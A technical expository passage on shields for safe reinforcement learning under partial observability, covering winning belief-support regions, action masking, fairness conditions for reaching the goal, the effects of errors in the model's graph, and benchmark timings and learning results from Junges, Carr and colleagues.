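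*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* also computes only a subset of the winning supports, because the belief-support MDP is too large to search completely. It searches part of the model for groups of winning supports in which the system can remain forever. From any other winning support, the system reaches one of these groups with probability one, so a planner can use them as its destination. A shield's region must also include the supports on the way there, because the shield has to determine which actions are safe before the agent arrives.

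## From winning region to allowed actions at run time

A winning region is a list of situations from which the agent can still succeed, whereas a learner needs a list of actions for the situation it is in now. The shield gets from one to the other by looking a single step ahead. Let $W$ be the region and $B$ the agent's current support. The shield allows

$$\nu(B)=\{\alpha : \mathrm{Succ}(B,\alpha)\subseteq W\},$$

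that is, every action after which each possible new support is again in the region. One step is enough because the computation of $W$ has already done the long-term reasoning. A strategy is admissible if it gives positive probability only to allowed actions.

Junges et al. and Carr et al. define shields slightly more loosely. Their shields allow only actions that keep the agent among winning supports, but may also block some of those actions. Blocking them does not affect safety, but it matters for reaching the goal, so here $\nu(B)$ always means the full set of actions that keep the agent among winning supports.

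### One step of the loop

The program keeps the current support and, for each observation $z$, the list $\mathrm{Win}(z)$ of largest winning supports. At every step it does the following.

1. It takes the new observation and updates the support, using the graph, the previous support and the last action.
2. For each available action, it collects all possible successors of the states in the support and groups them by observation. Each group is one possible next support.
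3. For each group, it looks for a stored set with the same observation that contains the whole group. If every group has one, it allows the action.
4. It masks the other actions, and the learner chooses among those that remain.
5. The agent acts, and the learner uses the reward to adjust its strategy as usual.

Bit vectors make the check in step 3 fast. A group fits into a stored set if no bit is 1 in the group and 0 in the set. The program has to find a single stored set that contains the whole group. Checking each state separately is not enough, because $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2\}$ can both be winning when $\{s_1,s_2\}$ is not.

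The program computes the allowed actions only for the supports it encounters, so the loop needs no table of all supports. Such a table would be impossible for a benchmark with $2.9\times10^{17}$ supports.

For a learner that assigns a probability $\pi(\alpha\mid h)$ to each action after history $h$, masking sets the blocked probabilities to zero and rescales the others:

$$\pi_\nu(\alpha\mid h)=\frac{\pi(\alpha\mid h)}{\sum_{\beta\in\nu(B)}\pi(\beta\mid h)}\qquad\text{for }\alpha\in\nu(B).$$

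If the learner gave every allowed action probability zero, the formula would divide by zero. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) choose uniformly among the safe actions in that case. A learner that scores actions instead of giving them probabilities picks the allowed action with the best score.

Suppose that the agent starts the maze in cell 6 and knows only that it is in one of the three corridors. With the maximal region, a run might go like this:

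| Observation | Support | Allowed | Blocked | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north, south | $\{6,7,8\}$ | north | south | north |
| east, south | $\{1\}$ | east, south | | south |
| north, south | $\{6\}$ | north | south | north |
| east, south | $\{1\}$ | east, south | | east |
| east, west | $\{2\}$ | east, west | | east |
| east, west, south | $\{3\}$ | east, west, south | | south |
| north, south | $\{7\}$ | north, south | | south |
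| north | $\{10\}$ | goal reached | | |

In the first row, going south could lead to 9, 10 or 11, which all look alike. The only stored set for "north" is $\{10\}$, which doesn't contain $\{9,10,11\}$. The agent's detour back into cell 6 is pointless but harmless, so the shield allows it.

Shrinking the support never removes an allowed action, so an agent can gain allowed actions by finding out where it is. In the Evade benchmark of Carr and colleagues, a robot must get past a faster pursuer and can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run they show, the shield blocks south and east at step 25, and the robot scans.

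Tracking the support without a shield gives no such protection. Carr and colleagues point out that a state estimator gives information only about the past, so an agent with access to one still has to learn from accidents which actions are dangerous.

### What the larger region permits

The incremental algorithm's first strategy for the maze gave a region of eight supports, counting subsets, while the maximal region has 14. We can compare how permissive the two shields are by counting the pairs of a support and an allowed action, excluding the goal.

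| Support | Region of the first strategy | Maximal region |
|---|---|---|
| $\{1\}$ | east | east, south |
| $\{2\}$, $\{4\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ | east, west in each | east, west in each |
| $\{3\}$ | east, west, south | east, west, south |
| $\{5\}$ | west | west, south |
| $\{7\}$ | north, south | north, south |
| $\{6\}$, $\{8\}$, $\{6,7\}$, $\{6,8\}$, $\{7,8\}$ and $\{6,7,8\}$ | outside the region | north in each |
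| **Pairs** | **13** | **21** |

(The 13 choices counted earlier for the maximal region covered only the supports $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{4\}$, $\{5\}$ and $\{7\}$, so the equal numbers are a coincidence.)

Six of the eight extra pairs belong to supports that the smaller region doesn't contain. The other two are south from cell 1 and south from cell 5. The smaller region's shield forbids both of these harmless moves because they lead to $\{6\}$ and $\{8\}$, for which it has no stored set. A learner using this shield could therefore never discover a reward in cell 6 or 8. Both shields are equally safe, though, since neither allows a move into cell 9 or 11.

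The shield built from the first strategy's region also allows more actions than the strategy itself, because a region specifies only where the agent may be, not how it gets there. From cell 3, the strategy always goes south, but the shield also allows east and west because $\{4\}$ and $\{2\}$ are in the region.

Allowing more actions slows down an agent that doesn't choose well among them. An agent that starts in cell 1 and picks uniformly among the allowed actions needs 24 moves on average to reach the goal with the smaller region and 36 with the maximal one, because it wanders into the two side corridors and back. The shortest route takes four moves.

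No winning strategy uses an action that the maximal region's shield blocks, by the argument given for the exact method, so this shield restricts only strategies that would violate the specification. Heck and colleagues call the corresponding property strong permissiveness. They restate an earlier result that one shield can both have this property and guarantee safety in fully observable MDPs where the agent must never enter a bad state. They also prove that one shield cannot always do both when some probability of entering a bad state is allowed.

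Their example has five states. The system moves from the start to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and in each the agent can choose a safe action or a fatal one. Suppose the acceptable probability of disaster is 0.5. A strategy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the two states is acceptable, but one that chooses it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent chooses the fatal action in $s_1$, the shield can't distinguish between these strategies because it has no information about what the agent would have done in $s_2$. Blocking the fatal action in either state interferes with an acceptable strategy, but allowing it in both permits the unacceptable one.

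With a threshold of zero, every branch must be safe on its own, so the shield can decide from the current support alone, without considering what the agent would have done on other branches.

The same independence makes it easy to replace a shield while the agent is running. If the incremental algorithm finds a larger productive region halfway through an episode, the program can switch to it immediately, because the new region also contains the agent's current support. Heck and colleagues show that for shields with a probability threshold, updating after every step can allow an unsafe strategy even if each shield in the sequence is safe.

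### Safety needs no cooperation from the learner

To stay safe forever, the agent needs a region in which no support contains an AVOID state and every support has at least one allowed action, which makes the region deadlock-free. If the agent starts in such a region, every allowed action it takes leads to a support that is also in the region. The true state is always in the support, so the agent never enters an AVOID state. This holds for any admissible strategy, even one followed by a badly trained or malicious learner.

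A set of winning supports can fail the second condition. In the maze, both supports in $\{\{1\},\{3\}\}$ are winning, but every move from either one leads to a support outside the set, so the shield would block every action.

A deadlock-free region may still fail to lead to the goal, as the earlier example of $\{\{1\},\{2\}\}$ shows, so the region must also be productive. For the proof below, this means that from every pair $(s,B)$, where $B$ is a support in the region and $s \in B$, some path of allowed actions leads to a goal state. Junges and colleagues define productivity using paths between supports. Such paths can exist even when the goal is unreachable from some hidden state, as in the counterexamples to the plain support graph.

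A shield that enforces only safety would let the agent enter dead ends. If cell 9 were a harmless pit with no exit instead of a forbidden cell, such a shield would let an agent in cell 6 go south, trapping it there. A reach-avoid shield blocks the move because no path leads from the pit to the goal.

### Why reaching the goal requires fairness

Even with a productive region, a shield only removes actions and can't make the agent take a particular one. In the maze, an agent that always goes east from cell 1 and west from cell 2 uses only allowed actions and never reaches the goal. The guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the learner, which Junges et al. and Carr et al. call fairness. A strategy is fair if, wherever the agent returns infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action infinitely often. By their theorem, every fair, admissible strategy wins from every support in the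 region.

The proof is easiest to follow over pairs of a state and a support. Suppose a run continues forever without reaching the goal.

1. There are finitely many pairs, so the run visits some pair $(s,B)$ infinitely often.
2. The region is productive, so a path of allowed actions leads from $(s,B)$ to a goal state. By fairness, the agent takes the first action of this path from $(s,B)$ infinitely often.
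3. Each time, the system moves to the next pair on the path with the same positive probability. With probability one, the run therefore visits that pair infinitely often too.
4. The same argument applies to the next pair and the one after it, until the path arrives at the goal. So a run that never reaches the goal has probability zero.

Step 3 would fail for supports alone, because the probability of moving from one support to another can fall with every attempt, as it did in the example where repeated failure made the hopeless state more likely. The probability stays fixed when the state is part of the pair. Junges and colleagues sketch a similar argument with Markov chains. A finite chain ends up with probability one in a group of states that it never leaves, and productivity ensures that every such group contains a goal.

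The proof also shows why the shield has to allow the full set $\nu(B)$. A shield that allowed only east in $\{1\}$ and only west in $\{2\}$ would satisfy the looser definition, since both moves stay among winning supports. Any agent using this shield would be fair, because it would take every allowed action again and again, but it would never leave the two cells.

Junges and colleagues' fairness condition requires the agent to take every action infinitely often at each recurring *support*, which is slightly too weak. For example, a machine might have two states, idle and ready, that look the same to the agent, and switch between them at every step. Pressing a button reaches the goal with probability 1/2 if the machine is ready and does nothing if it is idle. The agent can press or wait, and it doesn't know the starting state.

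Until the agent succeeds, its support is always {idle, ready}. An agent that always presses wins almost surely, because the machine is ready at every second press. But an agent that alternates between pressing and waiting might press only when the machine is idle, and then it never reaches the goal. It still counts as fair, because it takes both actions infinitely often at the only support it sees. The proof needs fairness at each pair, and this agent never presses at the pair with the ready state. Carr and colleagues define fairness in terms of states, which also excludes this agent if "states" means the hidden ones.

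An agent avoids this problem if it chooses at random and gives every allowed action a probability of at least $\delta>0$, whatever the history. If $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $N$ the number of pairs, the agent follows a given path to the goal with probability at least $(\delta p)^N$. The probability of avoiding the goal forever is then zero, as with the uniform strategy of the exact method.

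### Which learners are fair

Junges and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning strategies are fair because they randomise over all actions. This is true of many learners during training, but depends on the algorithm and how long exploration lasts.

Carr and colleagues combine shields with five learning algorithms. Three of them, REINFORCE, PPO and discrete SAC, train a network that outputs a probability for each action. The usual output layer makes every probability positive, and masking keeps those of the allowed actions positive. The agent is fair as long as it samples its actions from these probabilities and those of the allowed actions stay above some positive bound. If the designer makes the agent always take the most probable action after training, it is no longer fair.

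The other two, DQN and DDQN, estimate the future reward of each action and normally choose the action with the highest estimate. To explore, they commonly pick a random action with some probability $\varepsilon$. The agent is fair if $\varepsilon>0$ is fixed and the random choices are made among all allowed actions. If $\varepsilon=0$, the agent is greedy, and two wrong estimates are enough to keep it moving between cells 1 and 2 forever.

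Many training schedules reduce $\varepsilon$ over time, and reducing it too quickly can mean that the agent never tries the action it needs. If the agent explores on its $n$-th visit to a situation with probability $1/n^2$, the expected number of explorations there stays below two, however many visits it makes. With probability $1/n$, the expected number grows slowly but without limit.

Better learning doesn't necessarily help the agent reach the goal. If the designer rewards every visit to cell 5 and gives no bonus for reaching the goal, where the episode ends, the best strategy is to stay near cell 5. A learner that discovers this becomes less and less fair as it improves. The shield still keeps it safe, but to guarantee that it reaches the goal, the designer has to change the reward or force a random allowed action every so often.

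### No limit on the time to the goal

Carr and colleagues stress that the guarantee has no upper bound on the number of steps. Under the maximal region, a random agent in the maze takes 36 steps on average, but for any number of steps, there is some chance that it needs more.

The average number of moves can also be very large. Consider a corridor of 20 cells with two safe actions in each cell. One moves the agent one cell forward, and the other sends it back to the beginning. All supports are winning, so the shield blocks nothing, and an agent that chooses at random needs about 2.1 million moves on average to reach the end. Learning can greatly reduce this number, but the shield doesn't help with that.

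A designer who needs a deadline can put it into the specification. Carr and colleagues mention that shields also exist for reach-avoid requirements with a limited number of steps or a limited cost. A deadline makes the requirement stricter, however. If every move may fail with some small probability, no strategy is certain to reach the goal within a fixed number of steps, so the winning region contains no situation in which the agent still has to move.

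### What the designer has to know

The shield relies on the graph, the starting support and each state's observation, and uses no probabilities or rewards. Carr and colleagues call a model with this information a partial model and distinguish two ways its graph may relate to the real one.

- **The graphs coincide.** A transition is possible in the model exactly when it is possible in reality. A reach-avoid shield computed from the model is then also one for the real system.
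- **The model overapproximates reality.** Every real transition is in the model, which may contain others that never happen. A shield for avoidance alone still works.

Written with $P$ for the real transition probabilities and $P'$ for those of the model, the second condition is

$$P(s,\alpha,s')>0\ \Rightarrow\ P'(s,\alpha,s')>0.$$

Carr and colleagues' definition requires every transition in the true POMDP to exist in the partial model. This direction is easy to get wrong. Just before the theorem on avoidance, they write the reverse, that each transition in the partial model must exist in the true POMDP. In their later paper on compositional shields, they reverse the formula, but the sentence after it is correct.

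The formal definition is the right one. If the model contains every real transition, the support computed from it always contains the true state, though it may also contain states the system can't be in. The shield allows only actions that are safe from every state in the support, so these actions are also safe from the true state.

**A missing transition can make the shield unsafe.** Suppose the floor is slippery and an agent that goes south from cell 1 sometimes slides past cell 6 into the forbidden cell 9. If the model omits this slide, the maximal region's shield allows the move, and a random agent eventually ends up in cell 9.

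A transition missing from the model can also make the support leave out the agent's true state. Suppose that going south from cell 3 sometimes takes the agent to cell 8 instead of 7. Because the two cells look the same, a model without this transition gives the support $\{7\}$ whichever cell the agent is in. The shield then allows south, which leads from cell 8 to the forbidden cell 11.

Some omissions from the model can be detected at run time. If a move north from $\{6,7,8\}$ fails and the agent stays in its corridor, it observes "north, south", which is impossible in a model where moves always succeed. The update then returns an empty support. A program that doesn't check for this case would allow every action, because an empty support has no successors outside the region. The program should treat an empty support as proof that the model is wrong and switch to some emergency behaviour.

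**A transition that exists only in the model can break the guarantee of reaching the goal.** Suppose cell 6 is a pit that an agent can drop into from cell 1 but never climb out of, while in the model a climb north sometimes succeeds. The exact method then counts $\{6\}$ as winning, and the shield lets the agent go south from cell 1. Once in the pit, the agent keeps trying to climb out forever, though it stays safe because the shield blocks the move from 6 to 9. An agent that starts in cell 1 and chooses uniformly among the allowed actions reaches the goal with probability only 1/5, although it could have avoided the pit by going east.

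Adding transitions that never occur in reality can also make the region too small. If the designer, as a precaution, adds the possibility that a move south from cell 3 ends in cell 6 or 8, the agent can never be sure that it is in cell 7 after going south, so the shield can't let it continue to the goal. The maximal reach-avoid region shrinks from 14 supports to two, $\{7\}$ and $\{10\}$. A shield for avoidance alone would let the agent move safely around the upper cells, but the agent would have no way to reach the goal from any of them.

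An engineer can write down the graph for some systems, such as a game or a warehouse with known machinery, but it is harder to obtain from data. No amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible, so a graph made only of observed transitions tends to miss some, which can make unsafe actions look safe. For example, a transition with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand attempts.

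Recent methods for fully observable MDPs learn more from data in exchange for weaker guarantees. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that errors in estimated probabilities undermine a shield's guarantee. Its method learns a set of plausible models from sampled transitions and builds a shield that is safe with high confidence rather than certainty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent explores and updates the shield as the estimates improve, but it still assumes the graph is known.

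Knowing the graph doesn't guarantee a useful shield. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares several shields for agents with unreliable perception, including the support-based one of Carr and colleagues. On the TaxiNet benchmark, the support-based shield had no winning support. If a sensor can confuse any two states, however rarely, its observations never eliminate a state from the support, so the shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the support. Shields that use the size of the probabilities can distinguish likely states from unlikely ones, but they have to give up the requirement that the probability of failure be zero.

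## Measured speed and size of winning regions

Junges and colleagues compared their incremental algorithm with the one-shot method and the decision-diagram search of the belief-support MDP. Each program had one core of a MacBook Pro, 6 GB of memory and 15 minutes per instance. The one-shot program was their own version of Chatterjee and colleagues' method. It used z3 instead of Minisat and included the graph search for winning observations, so its times aren't comparable with the 2016 results.

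The twelve instances come from six families of problems on a grid of $N\times N$ cells:

| Family | The robot's task | What the robot can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks | bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone and never collect a dangerous one | which of the two rocks are valuable, until it samples them from a neighbouring cell |
| Refuel | cross the grid from corner to corner, avoid an obstacle on the diagonal and recharge before the battery is empty | its exact position and battery level |
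| Evade | reach a destination before a faster pursuer catches it | the pursuer when it is out of range, unless the robot scans the grid instead of moving |
| Avoid | keep its distance from patrols that follow known routes at uncertain speeds | exactly where on their routes the patrols are |
| Intercept | meet another agent before that agent leaves through one of two exits | the other agent, unless it is nearby or in a central corridor |
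| Obstacle | find the exit of a grid with fixed traps, from an uncertain start and with unreliable moves | its own position, except that it notices a trap or the exit |

### Running times

In the next table, the first number after each name is $N$. The second is the battery capacity in Refuel and the range of vision in Evade, Avoid and Intercept. All times are in seconds. "First strategy" is the time the incremental program took to find a strategy that wins from the given start, and "fixpoint" is the time it took until it could add nothing more.

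The one-shot method appears in two columns. For the "ideal" column, Junges and colleagues searched by hand for the smallest memory and the smallest path bound $k$ (in steps of five) that gave a result. For the "fixed" column, they used two memory states and $k=30$ throughout.

| Instance | States | Supports | First strategy | Fixpoint | One-shot, ideal | One-shot, fixed | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
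| Rocks(4) | 331 | $3.5\times10^{5}$ | 17 | 19 | 120 | timeout | 400 |
| Rocks(6) | 816 | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | 226 | 753 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | $5.6\times10^{14}$ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 219 |
| Refuel(7,7) | 302 | $7.4\times10^{19}$ | 2 | 3 | <1 | 37 | out of memory |
| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | $1.1\times10^{8}$ | 49 | 142 | 12 | timeout | timeout |
| Evade(7,2) | 8,108 | $4.4\times10^{11}$ | 576 | 613 | 270 | timeout | timeout |
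| Avoid(6,3) | 5,976 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | 10 | 167 | 22 | timeout | timeout |
| Avoid(7,4) | 13,021 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | 40 | 745 | 53 | timeout | timeout |
| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | $6.4\times10^{10}$ | 11 | 116 | 8 | 28 | timeout |
| Intercept(7,2) | 4,705 | $2.7\times10^{9}$ | 2 | 86 | 1 | 18 | timeout |
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | $1.1\times10^{9}$ | <1 | 2 | 1 | no strategy | 6 |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | <1 | 30 | 195 | no strategy | out of memory |

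The incremental program reached its fixpoint on all twelve instances, though Rocks(6) and Avoid(7,4) took more than 12 minutes of the 15-minute limit. It found a first strategy faster than the one-shot method with ideal parameters on six instances, more slowly on five, and in the same time on one. However, the one-shot times exclude the search for those parameters, a search that Junges and colleagues call time-consuming and unrealistic.

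With fixed parameters, the one-shot method solved only four instances and was slower than the incremental program on each. It could not solve the two Obstacle grids, because the smallest memories that gave a result there had six and five states. But larger parameters can make the method too slow. It solved Evade(6,2) in 12 seconds with one memory state and $k=20$, but ran out of time with two memory states and $k=30$. The larger setting permits every strategy that the smaller one does, so the slowdown came from the larger formula.

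Shortcuts explain only part of the incremental program's speed. On both Evade instances, both Avoid instances and Intercept(7,2), a memoryless strategy is enough, and the program found one with a single solver call, before it had stored any strategy that a shortcut could use. On these instances, it works much like a one-shot method that uses ranks instead of a path bound. It took about twice as long as the ideal one-shot method on Evade(7,2) but about half as long on Avoid(6,3).

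Shortcuts matter much more when the agent needs memory. On Obstacle(8), the program built a winning strategy in 12 rounds and less than a second, while the one-shot method needed 195 seconds with five memory states and $k=50$. On Rocks(6), the program needed 65 rounds and 226 seconds, and Junges and colleagues found no parameters for which the one-shot method finished.

These are single runs with randomisation switched off, and small changes to a formula can greatly change solver times. A difference between 8 and 11 seconds therefore means little, but a difference between 195 seconds and less than a second is unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone can repeat the runs with the 1.6 GB archive *Experiments for 'Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs'*.

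### Why the number of states is a poor guide

Rocks(6) has a sixteenth as many states as Avoid(7,4) but took slightly longer. The number of solver calls helps to explain this:

| Instance | States | Solver calls to fixpoint | Average time per call | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 4,291 | 0.007 s | 30 s |
| Rocks(6) | 816 | 13,650 | 0.055 s | 753 s |
| Avoid(7,4) | 13,021 | 1,027 | 0.73 s | 745 s |

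The averages are rough because the total time also includes searching the graph and building the formulas. A larger model makes each call slower, since the formula has variables for every state and constraints for every transition. The number of calls depends instead on how many simple strategies the program has to chain together. Avoid(7,4) needed four rounds and Rocks(6) needed 284.

The number of states still helps predict how long the incremental method takes. Across the twelve instances, its rank correlation with the time to fixpoint is about 0.8, where 1 would mean that both rank the instances in the same order. For the number of supports, the correlation is only about 0.3. For example, Refuel(7,7) has 130,000 times as many supports as Refuel(6,8), but the program finished it in half the time.

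Neither the number of states nor the number of supports predicts much about how the decision diagrams perform. They handled Rocks(4) with 331 states but ran out of memory on Obstacle(8) with 65. They also handled Refuel(6,8) but timed out on Evade(6,2), although Refuel(6,8) has about five million times as many supports. The number of observations is probably part of the reason. The description that Storm receives grows with the square of that number, and the square is about 1,300 for Refuel(6,8) and 4.8 million for Evade(6,2). All six instances with more than 2,000 observations timed out.

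The two Intercept instances differ mainly in how far the robot can see. Both have 4,705 states and 18,049 transitions, but the robot's longer range in the second raises the number of observations from 2,002 to 2,598 and cuts the number of supports by a factor of 24. In the second instance, the incremental program found its first strategy in 2 seconds instead of 11, and the one-shot method needed one memory state instead of two. The numbers of states and transitions alone therefore can't explain the difference in difficulty.

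### What the additional rounds add

The next table shows the winning region when the program found its first strategy and at the fixpoint. The last column gives the proportion of all supports that are in the final region.

| Instance | Region at first strategy | Region at fixpoint | Proportion of all supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(4) | $4.4\times10^{4}$ | $3.5\times10^{5}$ | nearly all |
| Rocks(6) | $1.8\times10^{13}$ | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | nearly all |
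| Refuel(6,8) | $8.4\times10^{6}$ | $1.2\times10^{11}$ | 1 in 4,700 |
| Refuel(7,7) | $3.7\times10^{4}$ | $2.1\times10^{8}$ | 1 in 350 billion |
| Evade(6,2) | $5.0\times10^{7}$ | $1.0\times10^{8}$ | 91% |
| Evade(7,2) | $1.0\times10^{11}$ | $4.2\times10^{11}$ | 95% |
| Avoid(6,3) | $3.7\times10^{5}$ | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | nearly all |
| Avoid(7,4) | $6.9\times10^{10}$ | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | nearly all |
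| Intercept(7,1) | $6.2\times10^{3}$ | $9.2\times10^{4}$ | 1 in 700,000 |
| Intercept(7,2) | $2.1\times10^{3}$ | $2.9\times10^{4}$ | 1 in 93,000 |
| Obstacle(6) | $4.1\times10^{5}$ | $4.1\times10^{7}$ | 1 in 27 |
| Obstacle(8) | $4.5\times10^{9}$ | $3.8\times10^{14}$ | 1 in 760 |

The later rounds add starting situations and allowed actions but don't make the shield any safer, because the first region is already productive. They take half a minute on Obstacle(8) and almost 12 minutes on Avoid(7,4). The program computes the region once, before learning begins, so even 12 minutes matters little if training takes hours.

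The growth factors look more dramatic than they are. On Obstacle(8) the region grew by a factor of 84,000. But the count includes all subsets of a winning support, so each state that the program adds to a large support roughly doubles it. One winning support of 32 states accounts for $4.3\times10^{9}$ supports, and one of 48 states for $2.8\times10^{14}$. The whole increase could therefore come from a single support that gained about 16 states. (The real region may contain several large supports that overlap.)

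### Were the regions maximal?

Junges and colleagues could check their claim that the final regions are maximal only on Rocks(4), Refuel(6,8) and Obstacle(6), the three instances that the decision-diagram method finished. These are among the smallest models in the set. They include no Evade, Avoid or Intercept instances, so the claim is unchecked for three of the six families.

The comparison also relies on a search that tracks only supports and can therefore miss winning supports or include others that aren't winning. Agreement between the two programs is still strong evidence that their region is maximal. If the agent always notices that it has reached the goal, every path to the goal ends in a support made up of goal states, so the search of the support graph finds every winning support. The incremental program's region contains only winning supports, so if the two regions are equal, both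 are maximal. This applies to Obstacle(6), where the robot recognises the exit.

For the other nine instances, we can check whether the counts limit how many supports the region could be missing. On Rocks(6), the region and the set of all supports both have about $7.7\times10^{25}$ members, so at most about 1% of the supports can be missing. But a single group of 86 look-alike states would have that many non-empty subsets by itself, so the region could lack every support from the other 730 states without changing the rounded figure. On Refuel(7,7), only one support in 350 billion is in the region, so the counts give no useful limit.

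Running the incremental program again with one bit of memory would further test the claim that the first region is maximal. A larger region would disprove the claim, while an unchanged one would make it more credible but not prove it.

### Why the size of a region does not measure freedom

The last column of the region table counts all supports equally, including those that the agent never encounters. It is therefore not a measure of permissiveness, and the agent is not necessarily free in Avoid or tightly restricted in Refuel. For example, an agent that starts the maze in cell 1 always knows where it is afterwards, so it can encounter only the nine of the 14 winning supports that contain a single cell. Removing the other five from the region would not change its choices.

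Large supports also make up most of the count, so a small winning fraction can still leave a robot considerable freedom. On Obstacle(8), one support in 760 is winning, but a region of this size could come from one winning support that contains 48 of the 58 look-alike cells. A robot that couldn't tell which of those 48 cells it was in would still have a safe way to the exit.

In the Intercept instances, the number of winning supports falls from 92,000 to 29,000 when the robot sees farther. The number falls because better vision separates states that used to look alike, so many large supports no longer occur. The robot is no worse off, since it could ignore the additional information and act as before.

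Direct measurement requires following the agent. Junges and colleagues first did this with videos of agents that chose randomly among the allowed actions. These agents moved more freely with the larger regions, and every shielded agent reached its target, though often after many steps. The researchers later measured the difference over 250 paths for each kind of shield, dividing the number of actions the shield allowed along a path by the number available.

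The maze shows how such a ratio behaves. Take again an agent that starts in cell 1 and chooses uniformly among the allowed actions, and add up the allowed and available actions over an average run:

| | Region of the first strategy | Maximal region |
|---|---|---|
| Supports in the region | 8 | 14 |
| Moves per run | 24 | 36 |
| Available actions | 54 | 78 |
| Allowed actions | 48 | 72 |
| Ratio | 89% | 92% |

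The maximal region is 75% larger, but the ratio is only three percentage points higher. Each shield blocks six actions per run on average. These are harmless moves south from cells 1 and 5 with the smaller region, and fatal moves south from cells 6 and 8 with the maximal region. Blocking a fatal move lowers the ratio as much as blocking a harmless one, even though a shield is meant to block fatal moves.

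Dividing by the number of actions that the maximal region allows removes this flaw. The smaller region still scores 89%, and the maximal one now scores 100%. However, this version requires knowing the maximal region, which the 2021 experiments confirmed for only three instances.

### A later test on modified benchmarks

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* measures how often a shield leaves the agent with no allowed action. This 2026 paper tests the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues on versions of Obstacle and Refuel with noisier observations. In each of 200 runs per setting, a trained controller proposes actions, and the shield replaces those it doesn't allow. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action, as failed if the agent enters an unsafe state, and as safe if neither happens within a fixed number of steps. The agent doesn't have to reach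 a goal for a run to count as safe.

On Obstacle, with 50 states and three observations, about 98–99% of the runs got stuck and the rest failed. An agent in a deadlock-free region can't get stuck if the model is right, so presumably these runs started outside the region or the model didn't match the test environment. A mismatch is possible because the shield used single estimates of the observation probabilities, while the test runs drew them from intervals.

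On Refuel, with 344 states and 29 observations, the shield's program failed to finish because it listed the reachable supports one by one and there were too many. The incremental solver does not list them, and in 2021 it took three seconds on a Refuel model with 302 states. But the 2026 version of Refuel also hides whether the robot has crashed and whether it has any fuel left, so the earlier time is weak evidence of how the solver would perform on the newer model.

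Noise had much less effect on CartPole, a balancing task with 82 states and 82 observations, where a single observation almost identifies the state. The support-based shield did about as well there as shields that use probabilities. Roughly 97–99% of runs were safe, and none got stuck.

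## Deep reinforcement learning with the shield on, off and phased out

Carr and colleagues tested whether deep reinforcement learners, which represent their strategy or their reward estimates as a neural network, learn better with the shield than without it. The size of a winning region doesn't show this. Their study, published at the AAAI conference in 2023, is still the main evidence on how shields affect learning when the state is hidden.

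The researchers computed each shield once, before training, with the incremental algorithm. They passed the allowed actions to the learner through the masking function of TF-Agents, a library of learning algorithms. They trained each learner with and without the shield, and gave it either the plain observation or the belief support as input.

| Domain | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | exit +1,000, trap −1,000, each move −1 |
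| Refuel(6,8) | destination +10 |
| Rocks(4) | valuable rock +10, delivery +10, dangerous rock −10 |
| Evade(6,2) | escape +10 |
| Intercept(7,1) | meeting the other agent +1,000, its escape −1,000, each move −1 |
| Avoid(6,3) | goal +1,000, capture −1,000, each step −1 |

Computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. These times equal the fixpoint times of the 2021 experiments, so the shields presumably use the final regions.

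REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes, while DQN, DDQN, PPO and discrete SAC each trained for 100,000 steps. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, or 350 in Evade. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the average reward over ten test episodes.

Rewards in these domains are sparse, meaning that the agent can earn almost nothing before the end of an episode. The rewards listed for Refuel and Evade include no penalty for moves or disasters, so a disaster only deprives the agent of the chance to earn the final +10. The researchers also set the discount factor to one, so the step limit is the agent's only reason to hurry in these two domains.

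### Violations during and after training

Carr and colleagues counted how often REINFORCE violated the specification, averaged over the six domains:

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

According to the paper's caption, these numbers are violations per episode and an episode can contain at most one, so they must be totals over 5,000 episodes. Without a shield, 63% of the training episodes included a violation. If the second column also covers 5,000 episodes, the trained agent still had a violation in 20% of them.

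Only the zeros follow from a theorem, and that theorem assumes the model has the right graph. In these experiments the model couldn't be wrong, because the simulated environment, the shield and the program that tracks the support all came from the same description in Storm. The zeros therefore confirm that the software works, but they don't test whether an engineer could write a correct model of a real robot's surroundings.

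All the other numbers are measurements on grids with four to seven cells per side. The comparison with the unshielded learner also depends on the rewards. For example, adding a large penalty for collisions in Evade might reduce them.

### Why blocking actions speeds up learning

In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random without a shield hits a trap after about 12 steps on average. It gets a large negative reward in 95% of its episodes, so it seldom receives the reward for reaching the exit. With the shield, a random agent can't hit a trap. It reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average and earns about 953 of a possible 1,000 points before it has learned anything.

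This matters especially for REINFORCE, which updates at the end of each episode, making the actions in it more or less likely according to the reward that followed. The agent can learn what to avoid from crashes, but it learns where to go only from episodes that reach the exit. With the shield, nearly every episode does. In Obstacle, most of the improvement comes directly from the shield, and the agent only has to learn a shorter route.

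Carr and colleagues illustrate another advantage of shielding with an environment of three regions. Region A is a harmless dead end, every path in region B leads to the goal, and region C has short paths to a reward but a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters B in only a third of its episodes. Because disaster in C is rare, the agent may collect several quick rewards there and come to prefer C before it first experiences the penalty. A reach-avoid shield blocks both A and C from the beginning.

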